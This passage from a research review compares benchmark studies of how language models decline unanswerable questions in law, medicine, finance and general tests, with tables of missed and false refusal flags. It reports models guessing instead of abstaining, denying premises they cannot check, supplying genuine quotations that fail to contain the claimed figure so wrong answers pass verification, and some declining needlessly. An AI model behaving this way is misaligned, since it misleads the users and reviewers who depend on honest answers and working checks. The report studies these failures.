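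Some failures also remain however good the search is. No collection contains the opinions of a fictional judge, and Magesh and colleagues point out that a new or unsettled legal question may have no documents that answer it definitively. A search also can't supply a fact the client has left out. Das and colleagues conclude that better retrieval alone is unlikely to solve the problem, and recommend work on checking premises and staying faithful to the evidence.

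A firm can decide what to improve by having lawyers examine about 50 questions whose retrieved context was insufficient and record whether the missing law was already in the collection. If it usually was, the firm should improve the search. If the law exists but the collection lacks it, the firm should add it. If a fact was missing or no settled law exists, the system has to ask for more information or decline to answer, and improving how it does so will help more than a new embedding model.

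## How well models decline in medicine, finance and general tests

Several studies outside law removed the answer on purpose and counted how often models declined to answer, which the tests of complete legal systems did not do. Some also counted how often models declined when the answer was present.

### A diagnosis missing from the list

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, ran a medical counterpart to Demir's experiment with missing holdings. They gave 23 models 2,382 clinical questions, each with a list of possible decisions, and replaced the correct decision with "none of the above". If a scan showed an inflamed appendix, for instance, the list might offer three other abdominal diseases and "none of the above". The models had to answer at once, without reasoning.

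In a second experiment, on 2,501 questions, the researchers kept the right answer in the list and added an option to abstain. Every abstention was therefore a false flag, although some replaced an answer that would have been wrong.

| Model | Right on the original questions | Missed flags, answer removed | Missed flags on questions it had got right | False flags, answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
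| Jev 1.14 | 77.7% | 33.7% | 29.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.9% | 31.0% | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 82.3% | 34.1% | 29.5% | 4.2% |
| D3-27B | 82.5% | 33.0% | 29.9% | 2.9% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | 72.1% | 48.9% | 45.2% | 1.7% |

Jev 1.14 was also tested in Demir's study, where it picked a holding in 30.1% of the questions that had no correct one. The two rates are close, but the medical test was easier in one respect, because it offered "None of the above" only where that was the right answer. A model that always chose that option would have had a perfect score.

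Reasoning first doesn't stop models from answering when no option is valid. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), models reasoned step by step and were told in the prompt that there might be no valid option, but they still picked an option in 9.9% to 52.2% of the questions whose right answer was missing. On questions that a model had reliably solved with the answer present, the rate was 10.2% for GPT-5 and 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.

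Du and colleagues also found that Jev's probabilities were more useful when they asked about each option separately ("Is appendicitis the correct diagnosis?") and rescaled the results. Among the 5% of answers with the highest probabilities, accuracy rose from about 95% to over 99%. The same change made D3-27B's probabilities less useful, so a legal team would have to test it on its own model.

### Questions about a patient's record

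Answering a question about one patient from that patient's history is a closer parallel to legal RAG. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) compared ways of choosing which parts of a long history to give to four models. The models handled 14.8% of the unanswerable questions correctly with the full history and 33.5% with passages from a search by meaning, so they still missed about two flags in three. However, accuracy on answerable questions was lower with that search (50.2%) than with a hybrid search (63.1%). These accuracy figures count both wrong answers and needless refusals as errors, so they don't give a false-flag rate.

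*ClinTraceBench* (2026) includes 1,500 questions about facts that never come up in a patient's conversations with doctors. The correct answer to each is "insufficient information". The table shows how often each model gave a different answer.

| Model | No record | Last visit only | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 100% | 0.6% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 79.6% | 7.4% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek | 64.5% | 11.7% | 29.9% |
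| GPT-4o-mini | 31.5% | 10.5% | 30.2% |

All four models missed more flags when given the full record than when given only the last visit, probably because a longer record contains more facts that resemble the missing one. This is a problem for law, where giving the model a whole statute is a good way to include its exceptions but also adds more of these similar facts. A team that switches from passages to whole documents should therefore measure missed flags again. The new test should also include answerable questions, which this part of *ClinTraceBench* lacked.

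### Company filings and bank documents

In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested ten open models on financial reports from 45 large US companies. All ten models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Each of the 1,000 questions asked for one figure and came with three pages. For 125 questions, none of the pages contained the figure, and the correct reply was "not found". An answer had to name the page and quote the text containing the figure. A program then checked that the page was one of the three and that the quotation was exact and contained the figure.

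The study doesn't report false flags separately. The last column below, calculated from the other published counts, is an upper limit on their number because it also includes answers that failed a check.

| Model | Missed flags | Right, with valid evidence | Wrong, but passed every check | Declined or failed a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 13.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.4% | 74.4% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
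| Gemma-3-12B | 22.4% | 61.4% | 13.4% | 25.3% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0% | 42.3% | 12.0% | 45.7% |

These missed-flag rates are much lower than the medical ones. Nemotron missed no flags, probably in part because it tends to decline questions in general, but Qwen missed almost none and had the highest accuracy.

The ten models failed to reply "not found" 82 times in total. The program missed 73 of these failures because the figure the model supplied passed every check. The quotations were genuine but did not contain the figure the question asked for. The string comparison suggested earlier for legal quotations has the same weakness.

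Nandula also gave each model a second attempt after a failed check. This raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the check, and for four models it significantly increased that number. Telling a model that its quotation failed can prompt it to find a line that contains its wrong figure. A legal program that retries should have the model work through the question again and should accept a refusal on the second attempt.

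Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026), in *FinRAG-12B*, describe a model they built for banks' customer chat services. In 22% of its training examples, the passages were on the right subject but did not contain the answer. The model declined 12.0% of 258 test questions, each given with five retrieved passages. Before this training, it declined 4.3%, which the researchers call unsafe. GPT-4.1 declined 20.2%, which they call excessive.

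Refusal rates alone can't justify those labels. The paper does not state how many of the 258 questions were unanswerable, but its other results allow a rough estimate. One badly trained version refused 46.5% of the questions, and 39% of those refusals were correct, so at least about 47 questions (18%) had no answer in the passages. A version close to the final one made about 19 correct refusals and 15 false ones, so it apparently missed at least 28 unanswerable questions. If so, GPT-4.1's 20.2% refusal rate is not obviously too high.

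After a US credit union adopted the model, the share of queries resolved without a person rose from 77.4% to 84.5%. This doesn't show that the extra answers were supported, because a model that misses more refusal flags also sends fewer customers to a person.

### Does reasoning still make models worse at declining?

*AbstentionBench* covers a much wider range of questions. Its twenty datasets include questions of opinion and questions with unknown answers, false premises, outdated facts or missing details. For example, the researchers made mathematics problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

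A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged from each question and response whether the response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. For most of the twenty models tested, few abstentions were false flags, but missed flags varied widely. The models abstained on nearly all the questions that called for it in one set about unknown facts, but on almost none of those in MediQ, a medical set which withholds details about the patient, much as the Colorado study withheld facts about the worker.

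To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. Correct abstentions fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. Expressions of doubt often appeared in the written reasoning but not in the final answer. This is probably because this kind of training rewards correct final answers and seldom includes unanswerable questions.

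Those models date from early 2025 or before, but newer tests point the same way:

- *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions. The reasoning versions lag further behind on abstaining, relative to how well they answer.
- In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether models decline impossible instructions to a robot, GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning settings.
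- Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, switched reasoning on and off in 13 models. Without retrieved text, reasoning significantly lowered correct abstentions for eight of them and raised them for none.

When models were given retrieved text, however, *DeclineCraft* found that the effect of reasoning varied by model. Reasoning raised Qwen3 8B's correct abstentions from 35.0% to 63.4% but lowered Gemma 4 31B's from 83.3% to 65.0%. The *AbstentionBench* finding therefore still holds for models that answer from memory, but not always for RAG. A legal team should test its model at each reasoning setting it might use.

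### What retrieval changes

*DeclineCraft* consists of 1,000 questions about the computer game Minecraft, whose rules change with each update. The search could reach only wiki pages from before April 2025, but 300 of the questions concerned features documented later, such as the protection copper horse armour gives. The missing pages are like last month's amendment missing from a legal collection.

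| Model, reasoning off or at its default | Missed flags, no retrieval | Missed flags, one search | False flags, one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.0% | 12.3% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.0% | 16.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 57.0% | 29.7% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 51.0% | 55.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 97.7% | 64.0% | 1.0% |

In *DeclineCraft*, correct abstentions rose from 17.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with one search, averaged over 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Joren and colleagues saw abstentions fall with retrieval, but most of their questions had sufficient context. In *DeclineCraft*, passages that list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour give the model evidence that copper is missing.

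Letting the models request up to two more searches lowered correct abstentions again, to 46.4%, and raised accuracy on answerable questions by less than one point. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern on their general questions.

Thakur and colleagues also separate abstention from what they call premise denial. Asked about copper horse armour, one model answered that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give no protection. The model had no basis for this because its sources were too old. Such replies made up 13.8% of responses to unanswerable questions even with one search, and the researchers counted them as missed flags. The legal equivalent would be telling a tenant that no rent cap exists when the collection merely predates the cap. A test that accepts any negative reply as a refusal would count this error as a correct abstention.

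### Guessing without any passages

Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* tests what models know without retrieval. A language model generated its 6,000 questions in six fields from academic and industry sources. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it does not know, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly.

The leading models differ greatly in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Its earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) lists 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

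A high rate of guessing when the model doesn't know the answer does not always mean many wrong answers overall. A model that knows 70% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong on about 18% of all questions, about the same share as a model that knows 30% and guesses on 25% of the rest. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the model with the lowest rate, 1%, had only a billion parameters and presumably declined most questions.

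These figures come from tests without passages, so they measure how well a model judges whether it remembers the answer. A refusal flag requires the model to judge whether a retrieved text contains the answer. The table from *DeclineCraft* shows that the two abilities can be only weakly related. Of the five models, Qwen3 30B-A3B missed the fewest flags without retrieval but was second worst with it, while Gemma 4 31B missed 94.0% without retrieval and 16.7% with it. A model's rate on AA-Omniscience is therefore a poor basis for a firm to choose a model for its refusal flag.

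Frequent declining also does not show that a model declines for the right reason. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about findings in Arctic research, without the papers. Each question appeared once with the right answer and once without it, and always with an option to abstain. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions with the right answer and 74.1% of those without it, so only about 54% of its abstentions were justified, compared with the 50% expected from abstaining at random. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained when the right answer was present. On average, removing the answer raised abstention by only five percentage points. Some of the abstentions on questions with the right answer are understandable, because a model that has never seen an obscure finding has good reason to abstain.

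### What should carry over to law

The benefit of explicit instructions should carry over, and the best comparison is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was tested in both settings. In the Colorado study, instructions raised its correct deferrals from 8% to 44%. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) gave it questions about images in science and medicine, with the evidence hidden or altered in some of them. An instruction to abstain when unsure, with a warning about the consequences of mistakes, raised its correct refusals from 1.2% to 41.7%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 60.7% to 59.7%. Even with instructions, the model failed to flag more than half of the questions it should have declined in each study.

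When Madhusudhan and colleagues had a second copy of Sonnet verify the first one's answer, correct refusals reached 82.9%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell to 38.2%. This trade-off should also apply to legal questions. The models they tested were also better at declining when evidence was absent than when it was contradictory, since they tended to reconcile contradictory evidence. Models could make the same mistake when a search returns two versions of a statute.

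Error rates should not carry over from one task to another, because they vary too much even for a single model. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that when the right answer was missing, Gemini 3.8 Flash still answered 17% of questions on QuALITY, a reading test, 38% of difficult science questions and 54% of medical questions with images. Demir's 37.8% for the same model on CaseHOLD is in the middle of that range, though the formats differ.

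Much of this variation probably depends on whether the question has a short factual answer or calls for interpretation. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tests the same decision models on both kinds of question. When a list contained no correct choice, the models selected "none of the above" for 79% to 88% of lists from HotpotQA's factual questions, but for only 7% to 37% of lists from European Court of Human Rights cases. In human rights law, a wrong option is often arguable, so a model can nearly always produce an argument for it.

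People also find such questions harder to label. *Jev in Medicine* uses *PubMedQA*, a test in which the model must decide whether a medical study's abstract supports an answer of yes, no or maybe. Of 55 abstracts whose correct answer was "maybe", Jev recognised 15 and GPT-6 Sol 14. But a single human expert reached only 78% accuracy on the whole test, about the same as the two models, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

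For many legal questions, the text provided is relevant but doesn't clearly settle the answer. *CLADE* (2026), a test of drug questions, separates pages that name a disease from pages that name only the family it belongs to. Similarly, a statute that bans "vehicles" from a park may cover electric scooters but doesn't name them. The filings in Nandula's study don't raise this problem, because the figure is either on the page or not. The study's low missed-flag rates are therefore a fair guide to how well a good model might do on the tenant's deadline, but not on whether the landlord's deductions were reasonable.
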